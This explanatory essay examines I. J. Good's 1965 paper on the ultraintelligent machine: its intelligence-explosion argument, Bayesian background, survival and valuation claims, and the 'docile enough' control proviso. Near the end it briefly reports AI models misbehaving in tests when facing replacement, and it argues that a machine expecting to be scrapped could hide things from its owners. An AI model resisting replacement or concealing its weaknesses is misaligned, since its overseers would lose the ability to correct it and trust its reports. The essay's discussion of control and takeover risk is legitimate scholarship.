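# I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, beyond its famous passage

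## The paper and its author

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is a paper by the British statistician Irving John Good about the "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a machine that would far outdo every human being at every kind of thinking. He argued that humanity needs to build one early and that its designers could take ideas from the human brain. He thought it would design better machines, which would design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Academic Press published the paper in 1965, on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, edited by Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff.

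The paper is famous for the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the core argument for it takes three sentences. Most of the other pages are about memory, the statistics of words, the behaviour of neurons and what a meaning physically is.

### Good's career

Good (1916–2009) grew up in London, the son of a watchmaker from Russian Poland, and took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. In May of that year he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) describes his role there as "the main statistician", first under Alan Turing and then under two other section heads.

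Good's work on Turing's team shaped how he thought about evidence for the rest of his life. The team attacked the German naval Enigma cipher by giving each piece of evidence for or against a guess a numerical score and adding up the scores. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) records his account of the routine. When he arrived, his colleagues were writing every score to one decimal place. He proposed a coarser unit that turned most scores into single digits, which he reckoned halved the work. One morning he asked Turing whether the method was really Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and Turing replied, "I suppose so."

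After the war Good lectured at Manchester, where he contributed to an early stored-program computer, and then spent most of two decades in British and American government research. He moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute in 1967 and stayed in Blacksburg until his death. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) credits him with fundamental contributions to Bayesian inference, the school of statistics that treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, finds one theme throughout Good's work, his conviction that people can reason clearly about many important questions only in terms of probability. Cox adds that British statisticians respected Good's originality but found his work too far from the mainstream to absorb easily. Good himself remarks in the 1965 paper that few statisticians in 1950 accepted his view of rational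 inference, and that those who did were still a minority.

### Dates and proportions

The paper grew out of two talks Good gave, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a draft in April 1963, while he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analysis in the United States, and amended it slightly in May 1964. By the time the paper came out, he had moved to Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

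His table of contents gives the starting page of each section, and the lengths follow from that.

| Section of the paper | First page | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 31 | 2 |
| Ultraintelligent machines and their value | 33 | 4 |
| Communication as regeneration | 37 | 3 |
| Representations of "meaning" | 40 | 3 |
| Recall and information retrieval | 43 | 11 |
| Cell assemblies and subassemblies | 54 | 20 |
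| An assembly theory of meaning | 74 | 3 |
| The economy of meaning | 77 | 1 |
| Conclusions | 78 | 2 |
| Appendix on interactions | 80 | 3 |
| References | 83 | 6 |

The brain theory takes about a third of the paper, and together with information retrieval (how to find a document, or a memory, from a few clues) it takes more than half. The last-invention passage takes up part of page 33. Good was applying fifteen years of his own work to a new question, and 29 of the paper's 112 references are to his own publications, most of them on probability, information theory and retrieval.

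Good openly acknowledged that the paper was tentative. He offered no blueprint and did not discuss transistors or diodes, arguing that the share of speculation has to be highest in the early stages of any endeavour.

### The last-invention passage

Good begins his argument by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every mathematician but wrote poor prose would not qualify, nor would one that only equalled the best human in every field.

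Good then adds the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. It follows from this premise and the definition that the machine must be far better at designing machines than any person. The argument so far is deductive, and anyone who accepts the definition will find it hard to reject.

Good then infers that the machine could design "even better machines", that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would be left far behind. These conclusions no longer follow from the definition alone, which compares the machine with human designers but doesn't specify how much better each successor would be. Suppose the first redesign adds 100 points on some scale of ability, the second 50, the third 25, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is better than the last, yet the total gain never reaches 200. An explosion needs gains that stay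 the same size or grow from one generation to the next, and Good gives no reason on page 33 why they should. He refers the reader to three of his earlier writings.

Good answers one objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself step by step, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable. On that reading, a single machine that keeps rebuilding itself would be enough for an intelligence explosion, without a series of separate machines.

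Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", meaning that people could go on inventing but would no longer have to. He attaches a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". When he restates the claim in the paper's conclusions, he omits the proviso and adds that it is more probable than not that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century.

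### Neurons and synapses

Good expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, so he assumes some knowledge of natural ones in the rest of the paper. A neuron is a nerve cell that sends out brief electrical pulses, or "fires". It receives pulses from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

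In a simplified example, a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 0.8, and it has three excitatory synapses with strengths 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Pulses at the first two synapses add up to 0.9, so the neuron fires, but pulses at the last two add up to only 0.7, so it doesn't fire. If the weakest synapse strengthens from 0.3 to 0.4, pulses at the last two add up to 0.8 and the neuron fires. Like most theorists of his day, Good thought that learning physically consisted of such changes in synaptic strength.

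Good estimated that the human cortex, the brain's outer sheet, has about five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each. A speaker at the IEEE meeting had suggested 300,000 synapses per neuron. The cortex would have five trillion synapses at a thousand per neuron and 1,500 trillion at the speaker's figure, so estimates of what a machine would have to imitate were very loose.

### Probability, evidence and information

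Three quantities recur throughout the paper, and one example illustrates all three. A listener in a noisy room hears a word that was either "ship" or "sheep". The conversation has been about farming, so before hearing the word, the listener gives "sheep" a probability of 0.8 and "ship" 0.2. These are the prior probabilities, and they put the odds of "ship" at 1 to 4.

The listener then hears a sound with a rather short vowel. Suppose that in this noise a speaker who says "ship" produces such a sound 60 per cent of the time, and a speaker who says "sheep" does so 10 per cent of the time. The sound is six times as probable if the speaker said "ship" as if the speaker said "sheep". By Bayes' theorem, the listener should multiply the odds of "ship" by six, which turns 1 to 4 into 6 to 4. The posterior probability of "ship", the probability after the evidence, is therefore 0.6.

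The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that multiplying factor:

$$W(H:E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here H is the hypothesis and E the observation. The base-10 logarithm of 6 is about 0.78, or 7.8 in the tenths that the codebreakers called decibans. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a clerk can add up the weights of independent clues. If a second clue, independent of the first under either hypothesis, favoured "ship" by a factor of 20, it would add 13 decibans, and the odds would rise to 30 to 1. Good told Banks that he had been obsessed with the concept ever since Turing used it. In his later survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good ranked the topic almost as high as probability itself.

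Mutual information, in Good's usage, measures what an event does to a probability, where weight of evidence measures what it does to the odds:

$$I(E,F) = \log \frac{P(E \text{ and } F)}{P(E)\,P(F)}$$

The sound raised the probability of "ship" from 0.2 to 0.6, a factor of 3, so the mutual information between the two is the base-10 logarithm of 3, about 0.48. The odds rose by a factor of 6. The factor of 3 also applies in reverse, since the short-vowelled sound occurs 20 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent of the time when the speaker says "ship". This symmetry makes the measure useful for retrieval, where the link between a word and a document is equally strong in both directions.

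In information theory, "mutual information" now usually means an average over all possible pairs of events, and Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, always worked with averages. Good's value is for a single pair and can be negative. For "sheep" and the same sound, the factor is one half, so its logarithm is negative.

### Regeneration

Telegraph engineers had long dealt with pulses that blur as they travel. A pulse that leaves at a height of 1 may arrive at 0.83. If the only heights sent are 0 and 1, a repeater along the line can treat 0.83 as a damaged 1 and send on a clean 1. Engineers call this regeneration, and Good extended the word to any process that replaces a garbled signal with the clean one it most probably came from. Regeneration works only if the possible signals differ enough that noise doesn't cause one to be mistaken for another.

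His main example is hearing speech. No two people pronounce a word identically, and a listener who has understood it rarely remembers the exact sound. The listener has replaced the sound with the word, which leaves less to store and process. Good thought that the same thing happens with phonemes (the separate sounds of speech), words, sentences and finally meanings, and he argued that its function is always economy.

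Prior probabilities also affect how easily people understand speech. Good describes a trick for selling speech synthesisers. The seller tells the audience beforehand what the machine is going to say, and they then find it easy to understand.

Regeneration can be pure, where the listener settles on one word and forgets the rest, or probabilistic, where the listener keeps each word with its probability. Our listener had reached 0.6 for "ship" and 0.4 for "sheep". Suppose the speaker goes on, "...was shorn on Tuesday", a phrase twenty times as likely to follow "sheep" as "ship". A listener who kept the probabilities divides the 6 to 4 odds on "ship" by twenty and arrives at "sheep" with about 93 per cent confidence. A listener who had settled on "ship" still has "ship", with no record that the word was ever in doubt.

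Probabilistic regeneration discards less information than all-or-nothing decisions do. Because it keeps the alternatives, later processing takes more work, though still less than working with the raw sound. For most purposes Good recommended a compromise between the two methods. He was firmer about machines that recognize ordinary speech, where he said a chain of all-or-nothing decisions, each made before the next level was considered, would lose too much information unless people spoke with "priggish accuracy".

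### What provoked the paper

In his December 1993 interview with Banks, published in 1996, Good said that two sources had "provoked" him to write the paper. One was the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. IBM had asked Good to evaluate it during a few weeks' consulting in 1958 or 1959, and he believed his was the first evaluation. The other was *The Organization of Behavior*, a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, which proposed that a thought corresponds to a large set of neurons firing together as a unit.

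Good was recalling events some thirty years old, but the paper supports his account of the two influences, though Hebb's was larger than Rosenblatt's. Good modifies Hebb's theory over the twenty pages on the brain. He cites Rosenblatt mostly in passing, for a good survey of the literature and for a technical point about how neurons could learn without becoming ever easier to fire. Good also remembered his forecast as weaker than it was. He told Banks that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine, but in the paper he calls a vast artificial neural network the most likely route and gives the conventional computer a supporting role. The IBM visit had a more direct influence on a 1959 research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good copied a long passage on punched cards from that report into the 1965 paper to explain how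 a memory might be spread over many neurons.

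## The claim that human survival depends on the machine

Good begins the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He is claiming that people will die out without the machine and that they need it soon. His next sentence is about understanding the brain, and he never argues for either claim. In his conclusions he forecasts that the machine will transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he does not mention survival.

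### What Good offers in support

Good comes closest to giving a reason for this claim in two remarks early in the paper. While estimating the machine's monetary value, he says it "will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely". A few lines later he says such machines will create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He adds that all this may look fanciful but seems to him "very real and urgent".

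"Microbes" presumably stands for disease. "Men" could stand for war, or just as easily for poverty or overcrowding. Good doesn't mention the Cold War, nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. His remark about a good chance of surviving is also weaker than his opening sentence, since the machine could give humanity a good chance of surviving without being its only chance.

Good described some of the help he expected from the machines in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. James Barrat reprints a passage from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. In the passage, Good suggests that the machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and that they would need to because they would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing cheap robots.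 He assumes that disease will end, and doesn't discuss war in this passage.

### Evidence for a Cold War reading

Good was writing in the early 1960s, so the obvious guess is that he had nuclear war in mind. His career offers some support for this. He told Banks that he left Manchester in 1948 for the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, partly because "the Cold War was heating up" and he thought he could do more good in government service. He also said that he didn't much like lecturing and that Cambridge University Press had turned down his first book. The Cold War therefore influenced a career decision he made some fifteen years before drafting the paper.

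Cox reports a comment from the early 1950s that points the other way. Good said that if he had gone back to pure mathematics he might have discovered something that bad people would use to do harm, whereas his work at GCHQ was "pointless but harmless". The comment is weak evidence, because he was fond of jokes and couldn't discuss the work, but it would be an odd thing to say for someone who believed he was helping to hold off a catastrophe.

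Good was still doing government work when he wrote the paper. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was a consultant from 1962 to 1964 to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government. In the paper he thanks Mrs. Euthie Anthony of the institute for the "arduous task" of typing it. Thirty years later he told Banks that much of his work there was unclassified, but that he thought the institute would prefer him to discuss only a book on estimating probabilities.

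Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) includes two working papers that Good wrote for the division in the spring of 1963, when he was finishing his first draft. One is a 33-page survey of information theory, and the other is an 11-page paper on averaging a function over a sphere. The job put him among people who worked on national defence, but there is no evidence in these titles of a connection between the job and his claim about survival.

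The date of Good's first talk, October 1962, is suggestive too, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba that month. Good records only the month, so he may have spoken before, during or after the crisis. He had also written about an intelligence explosion before then, though not necessarily about survival. The publications list describes the 1965 paper as a much-expanded version of his January 1963 talk, *The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence*. That title suggests a talk about meaning and cost. Good could have added the paper's opening sentence at any point up to his last revisions in May 1964.

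War did interest Good as a statistician. Chess Programming Wiki's *Jack Good* lists his 1966 note *The Probability of War* in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*.

### The 1998 note

The best evidence is the playful third-person biography that Good wrote for the IEEE Computer Society when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In the passage that Barrat prints, Good quotes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and comments that those were his words "during the Cold War". He now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

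He ends by quoting another line from the 1965 paper, "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". A deus ex machina was the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to rescue characters from a hopeless situation. In 1965 the line ended a remark about how little anyone could guess about the design of later machines. After the remark about lemmings, it reads more like a warning that a rescuer made in our image may share our faults, though Good doesn't say so.

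Good presumably meant that building the machine will probably destroy us, though "suspects" leaves room for doubt. He can't have meant the new word quite literally, because "the extinction of man depends on the early construction" of the machine would mean that people can die out only if they build it early. The phrase "during the Cold War" may only date the original sentence, but he wrote it just before taking that sentence back, which suggests he thought the period helped to explain it. He was also looking back more than thirty years, and he had already misremembered another of the paper's forecasts when he spoke to Banks.

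The note reached print by luck. After Good's death, Barrat, a documentary film-maker, went to Blacksburg to interview Good's friends. One was Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and stayed close to him until he died. She recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but said she would have to check his papers before saying more. She then gave Barrat some papers that included a copy of the biography. Good had submitted it, Barrat says, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

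The main evidence for the reversal is therefore Barrat's quotation, with some support from what Pendleton remembered before she found the document. The Chess Programming Wiki's excerpts from Good's acceptance speech are about brain circuits and chess-playing machines.

Barrat also infers the dangers that Good did not name in 1965. He lists Soviet hostility, the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War, and elsewhere adds the nuclear arms race and pollution. He words part of this inference cautiously, writing that Good "already might have been thinking" about such problems. Kennedy's death is a weak candidate because it came in November 1963, seven months after Good finished his first draft. Barrat also suggests a link with Bletchley Park, reasoning that since machines had helped to defeat one mortal threat, a far better machine might deal with the next.

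Good probably counted nuclear war among the man-made problems, but the evidence for this is circumstantial apart from one late remark. The paper gives no argument that human survival depends on the machine, and this evidence doesn't provide one.

### Rebuilding the argument

To reach his opening sentence, Good would need something like these four premises:

1. Without the machine, humanity will probably die out.
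2. With the machine, humanity will probably survive.
3. Nothing else would save it.
4. The danger is close enough that a later machine would come too late, and hurrying doesn't make the machine itself much more dangerous.

Good comes near to stating only the claim that the machine would save us.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely a nuclear war had been over the previous sixty-six years. He put the total probability above 50 per cent, counting wars that began with an international crisis, an accident or false alarm, or the escalation of a conventional war. If the risk was the same every year, it was at least 1 per cent a year, so people had good reason to fear nuclear war in 1963.

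A nuclear war would not necessarily kill everyone. If one in ten such wars did, the risk of extinction would be about 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of surviving a given century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Good wrote of surviving "indefinitely", which would require reducing the yearly risk to nearly zero. His premise is therefore easy to defend over thousands of years but much harder to defend over a few decades, and a case for building the machine early requires the danger to be serious within decades.

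Greater intelligence would clearly help against disease, where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Its benefit is less clear for war, because governments can know how to avoid a war and still fight one. A machine that only gives advice can't stop them, and one with the power to stop them raises the problem of control. Also, if one side in the Cold War had been about to finish such a machine, the other would have had a reason to attack first. Good's proviso makes the benefit depend on the machine being docile, but his opening sentence doesn't include that condition. By 1998 he had largely given up the claim that human survival depends on the machine.

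The premise that humanity has no other way to survive looks to me like the weakest. Good expected that, until the machine arrived, people working very closely with ordinary computers would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats, and he doesn't explain why they would fall short. In 1963, between his first draft and his revisions, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Humanity then reached the end of the century without an ultraintelligent machine. This shows that people could survive that long without one, though the danger may still have been large and they may have been lucky.

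Whether building the machine early makes human survival more likely depends on the yearly risk of extinction without it and on how much rushing raises the chance that the machine kills everyone. Good estimates neither. If the machine would end every other danger and the yearly risk without it is 0.1 per cent, finishing it ten years sooner removes about one percentage point of risk. Rushing then makes survival less likely if it adds more than one point. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, rushing could add nearly ten points before it made survival less likely. Good thought the machine more likely than not to arrive by 2000, so by "early" he may have meant within a few decades.

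### A modern argument for haste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made a much more explicit case for moving fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player can stay safe by declining to play.

In *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) quotes Bostrom's answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who maintain that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine, everyone dies. Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He means that everyone now alive will die of ordinary causes anyway, and that superintelligence might develop the medicine to prevent it.

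Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which here means asking only what is good or bad for people who already exist. This favours haste. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,000 years if it arrives and goes well. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of killing her at once, it would offer her 100 years on average. Bostrom's models also allow for progress in safety, the quality of the extra years, and the possibility that later years matter less. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for superintelligence earlier still. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

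Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on nuclear war, because death from old age is close to certain without some medical breakthrough. But it concerns the survival of individuals. Good wrote about "the survival of man" and "the human race", and a species can go on as long as its members have children. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone may be attractive to the woman in the example, but it's terrible for the descendants who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who gives those descendants much weight will want to wait longer than she does.

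When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he acknowledged that he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk of human extinction. In the discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one. His case also has a version of the "nothing else" premise. If ordinary medical research could greatly extend lives, people alive today would have less reason to accept a dangerous machine.

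Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that the machine would save us. If they are right, even a large risk of nuclear war wouldn't justify building it, since doing so would replace a possible extinction with a certain one. They want governments to agree to stop. Good came close to their view in 1998, but he thought competition between countries made stopping impossible.

Part of his worry reappears in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce the danger, since they might use the extra safety as a reason to deploy sooner.

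## What the machine would be worth, and the risks Good listed

Good never argued for his claim that human survival depends on the machine, but he did estimate what the machine would be worth, because he expected the first one to be very expensive. His estimate, on pages 33 and 34, is partly a joke, but the arithmetic is serious enough to redo.

### The sum in keyneses

The unit is named after John Maynard Keynes, the economist whose ideas about preventing mass unemployment shaped government policy after the Second World War. Another economist, C. F. Carter, had estimated Keynes's value to the world as at least £100 billion, about three years of Britain's national output. Good gives the figure without Carter's reasoning and uses it as a unit, the keynes. He says an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more than one economist. Since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving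 indefinitely, he suggests valuing it at a megakeynes, or a million keyneses.

Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" The table converts his amounts at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

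| Item | Keyneses | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's value for the machine | 1,000,000 | 100,000 trillion | 280,000 trillion |
| Carter's minimum value for Keynes | 1 | 100 billion | 280 billion |
| Simulating a brain, neuron by neuron | 0.36 | 36 billion | 100 billion |
| The most Good thought obtainable | 0.001 | 100 million | 280 million |

A gamble breaks even when the prize, multiplied by the chance of winning it, equals the stake. If p is the chance that a millikeynes produces the machine, then

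$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.001, \qquad p = 10^{-9}$$

The spending breaks even at one chance in a billion.

Good's own figure seems to be ten times higher. The online transcription of the paper prints it as "108", with an editor's note to check the superscript. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the transcription probably lost a minus sign as well as the superscript, and Good probably wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. At that probability, the expected return is ten times the stake. He may have wanted a margin or made a mistake.

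He believed that the real chance was enormously better than either figure. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had said that anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains must guess the probability of various degrees of success. He guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that somebody would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He didn't say how much money it would take, so the guess can't be used directly in the later calculation.

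Breaking even is a weak test, because the money could be spent on other things. If £100 million spent on universities had a one in a hundred chance of producing a second Keynes, it would also return ten times its cost on average. Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance, and at one in a trillion the machine would be a terrible investment. Good knew how hard such judgments are. He says in the paper's introduction that estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred is one of the main difficulties in information retrieval, and he had written a monograph on the subject.

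The megakeynes is very large even for a machine that saves everyone, at about £30 million, or nearly $90 million, for each of the roughly 3.2 billion people then alive. The economist Jones (2025) puts the value that American policymakers now place on a life at around $10 million, in dollars worth far less than those of 1963. Good's figure makes sense only if it also covers people who haven't been born yet, which fits his phrase about surviving indefinitely and means that his valuation depends on his claim about survival.

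### If the sign is negative

In the sentence that introduces the megakeynes, Good also says that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might be worth a million keyneses less than nothing. He doesn't carry this doubt into the sum, but it's easy to do. Let q be the chance that the machine, once built, does as much harm as he hoped it would do good. The expected value of success, in millions of keyneses, is then

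$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-1) = 1 - 2q$$

If q is 25 per cent, the expected prize halves and the break-even chance of success rises to one in 500 million, which hardly matters. At 45 per cent it rises to one in 100 million, so Good's tenfold margin, if that is what it was, would be just enough. At 50 per cent the expected prize is zero. Above that, no chance of success justifies the spending, and a higher chance of success increases the expected loss.

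The harm needn't be the same size as the benefit. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without the machine, a good machine would make survival certain, and a bad one would kill everyone. A good machine would then raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, while a bad one would lower it by ninety. Building the machine improves humanity's chances only if the risk of getting a bad one is below 10 per cent. More generally, the risk of getting a bad machine has to be smaller than the risk of dying out without the machine.

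With a prize of a million keyneses, it makes little difference whether building the machine costs a thousandth of a keynes or a hundred times that. The result depends almost entirely on q, which Good doesn't estimate. If somebody is certain to build the machine, lowering q by one percentage point would be worth 20,000 keyneses in the first version of the sum, or 20 million times the whole budget he thought obtainable. Good never makes this calculation. Measured in his own unit, the case for spending on the machine's safety is far stronger than the case for spending on its construction, at least once construction looks likely.

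Jones does a modern calculation of this kind. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national output every year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, though the result depends on how much risk the spending would remove. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Unlike Good's calculation in megakeynes, Jones's argument needs no assumption about future generations.

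### Bowden's objection

B. V. Bowden, who ran the Manchester College of Science and Technology, said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good reports the remark to answer it, and mentions that a speaker at the IEEE meetings had said something similar.

Good concedes to Bowden that a machine that merely replaces one person would be uneconomical. On Good's figures, the $100 billion for a simulated brain would pay for five million educated people, if raising and educating a child cost $20,000. But he replies that Bowden has overlooked the intelligence explosion, and that if people could build a machine of ordinary ability, it's "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

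Good gives no reason for the factor of two. If the extra money buys a second brain's worth of neurons, his own evidence counts against him. He cites an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" In 1959 he had remarked that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as ours. On those figures, the number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. The chimpanzee comparison partly supports him, because it suggests that a modest physical difference can go with a huge difference in intellect. But then the difference must lie largely in how the neurons are organised, and somebody would have to discover a better organisation, which doubling the number of neurons would not provide.

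Good could have given a better reply to Bowden, who had denied only that a machine as intelligent as a person would be worth building. Good expected a computer's pulses to become about a million times as fast as the brain's. A machine that matched one able person but ran only a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Its builders might also be able to copy it with its education intact, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Speed and copying don't guarantee ultraintelligence, since a thousand years of mediocre mathematics may not produce one great theorem, but they would still make the machine worth building.

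Good could also have dropped the factor of two without harming his case. Even if ultraintelligence cost a million times as much as the simulated brain, the total would be about 360,000 keyneses, still well below a megakeynes. He only needs to assume that some affordable amount of money and research would get from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence. That may well be true, but his remark about doubling the cost is a guess and doesn't support it.

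Both men underrated machines that are good at only a few things. Bowden compared the machine with a whole person, and Good thought in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the "critical size" at which it could design a better one. Neural networks turned out to be useful well before that, because many jobs, such as reading cheques for a bank, don't require a person's full range of abilities. Barrat lists speech and handwriting recognition, credit approval and robot control among their uses in the early 2010s.

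### Redundancy and social disruption

Straight after mentioning the megakeynes, Good raises "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He presents this as the opposite of surviving indefinitely, which suggests he means something worse than mass unemployment. He could still mean unemployment, since in British English workers are "redundant" when their employer no longer has jobs for them.

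Good was blunter in 1959, when he wrote that after the explosion people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter. On this account, people lose their jobs either way, so what matters is how the machines treat people who have nothing left to offer them. Good concluded that designers must give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

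Good also worried about the speed of the change. If a mechanical brain is of little use until it nears the critical size, there will be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He valued research on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

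In the 1965 paper, Good says much less about adapting and hopes that the machines might solve the social problems they create. But if the transition is short, the problems and the proposed solutions will arrive almost together, and people will have little time to decide which solutions they want. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries.

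### Pain and dismantling

Good lists two ethical problems that concern the machine's own interests: whether it could feel pain, "especially if it contains chemical artificial neurons", and whether people should dismantle it once it becomes obsolete. He doesn't discuss either, but refers readers to an essay by the philosopher Michael Scriven and to his own 1962 essay, whose title includes the question of whether an android could feel pain.

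If pain depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, a machine with chemical neurons is more likely to feel it than an electronic one. If pain depends only on how the parts affect one another, a good enough electronic copy of the brain would feel it too. Good's word "especially" leans towards the first view without ruling out the second. He also took the possibility of chemical machines seriously, suggesting in the introduction that people might build small prototypes using DNA.

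In 1959 Good listed fifteen features of the brain, including "the fact that we can feel pain and pleasure", and asked how much importance designers of automata should attach to each. He noted that pain and pleasure can change behaviour without any understanding, and he planned to educate the 1965 machine partly by positive and negative reinforcement. This would not necessarily make the machine suffer, because reinforcement in his scheme raises or lowers the strength of connections, and a simple program can do that to a list of numbers. But a designer who copies the brain closely to get its abilities may unintentionally copy its capacity for pain. If that happened, the machine's suffering would have to be counted when estimating its worth, and the total could be large because Good wrote of "a great many" machines.

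The question about dismantling would come up very early. In Good's account, the first ultraintelligent machine designs a better one, so it becomes obsolete almost as soon as it has done its job. He also predicts that people will fear, respect and "perhaps even" love such machines, and people who love a machine will not want it dismantled.

Developers now routinely retire AI models, and at least one has a policy for doing so. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, barring exceptional cases. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and they correspond to Good's synaptic strengths. Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording its preferences about later models, though it didn't promise to act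 on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, safety tests in which some models had misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the possibility, which it called speculative, that models have morally relevant experiences.

A company that keeps the weights can run the model again, so retirement under this policy is closer to suspension than to dismantling. This might not be possible for a machine with chemical neurons, because its owners would need a way to read the strength of every connection. A machine that expects its owners to scrap it also has a reason not to be fully frank with them, which matters a good deal for the proviso.

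### The proviso

Good wrote that people need never invent anything after the ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this proviso. Read literally, it only limits his claim about inventions. If the machine isn't that docile, people must still invent at least a way to control it, without its help. Good doesn't say whether the condition will hold.

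The proviso looks circular as a safety plan. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its answer only if it is already willing to tell them the truth about its own weaknesses, and such a machine seems to be under control already. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted the proviso in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool at all.

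The best reply is that docility and control are different. A machine can be docile when people question it, but control has to last as it rebuilds itself and designs its successors. Similarly, someone can ask a trusted, honest locksmith how to keep out dishonest ones without any circularity. Good's wording fits this reading, because people can "keep" a machine under control only if they already have some control. Barrat takes the proviso to mean that we won't know how to control the machine and that it will have to tell us. That seems right about lasting control, but people would still have to secure the initial docility themselves.

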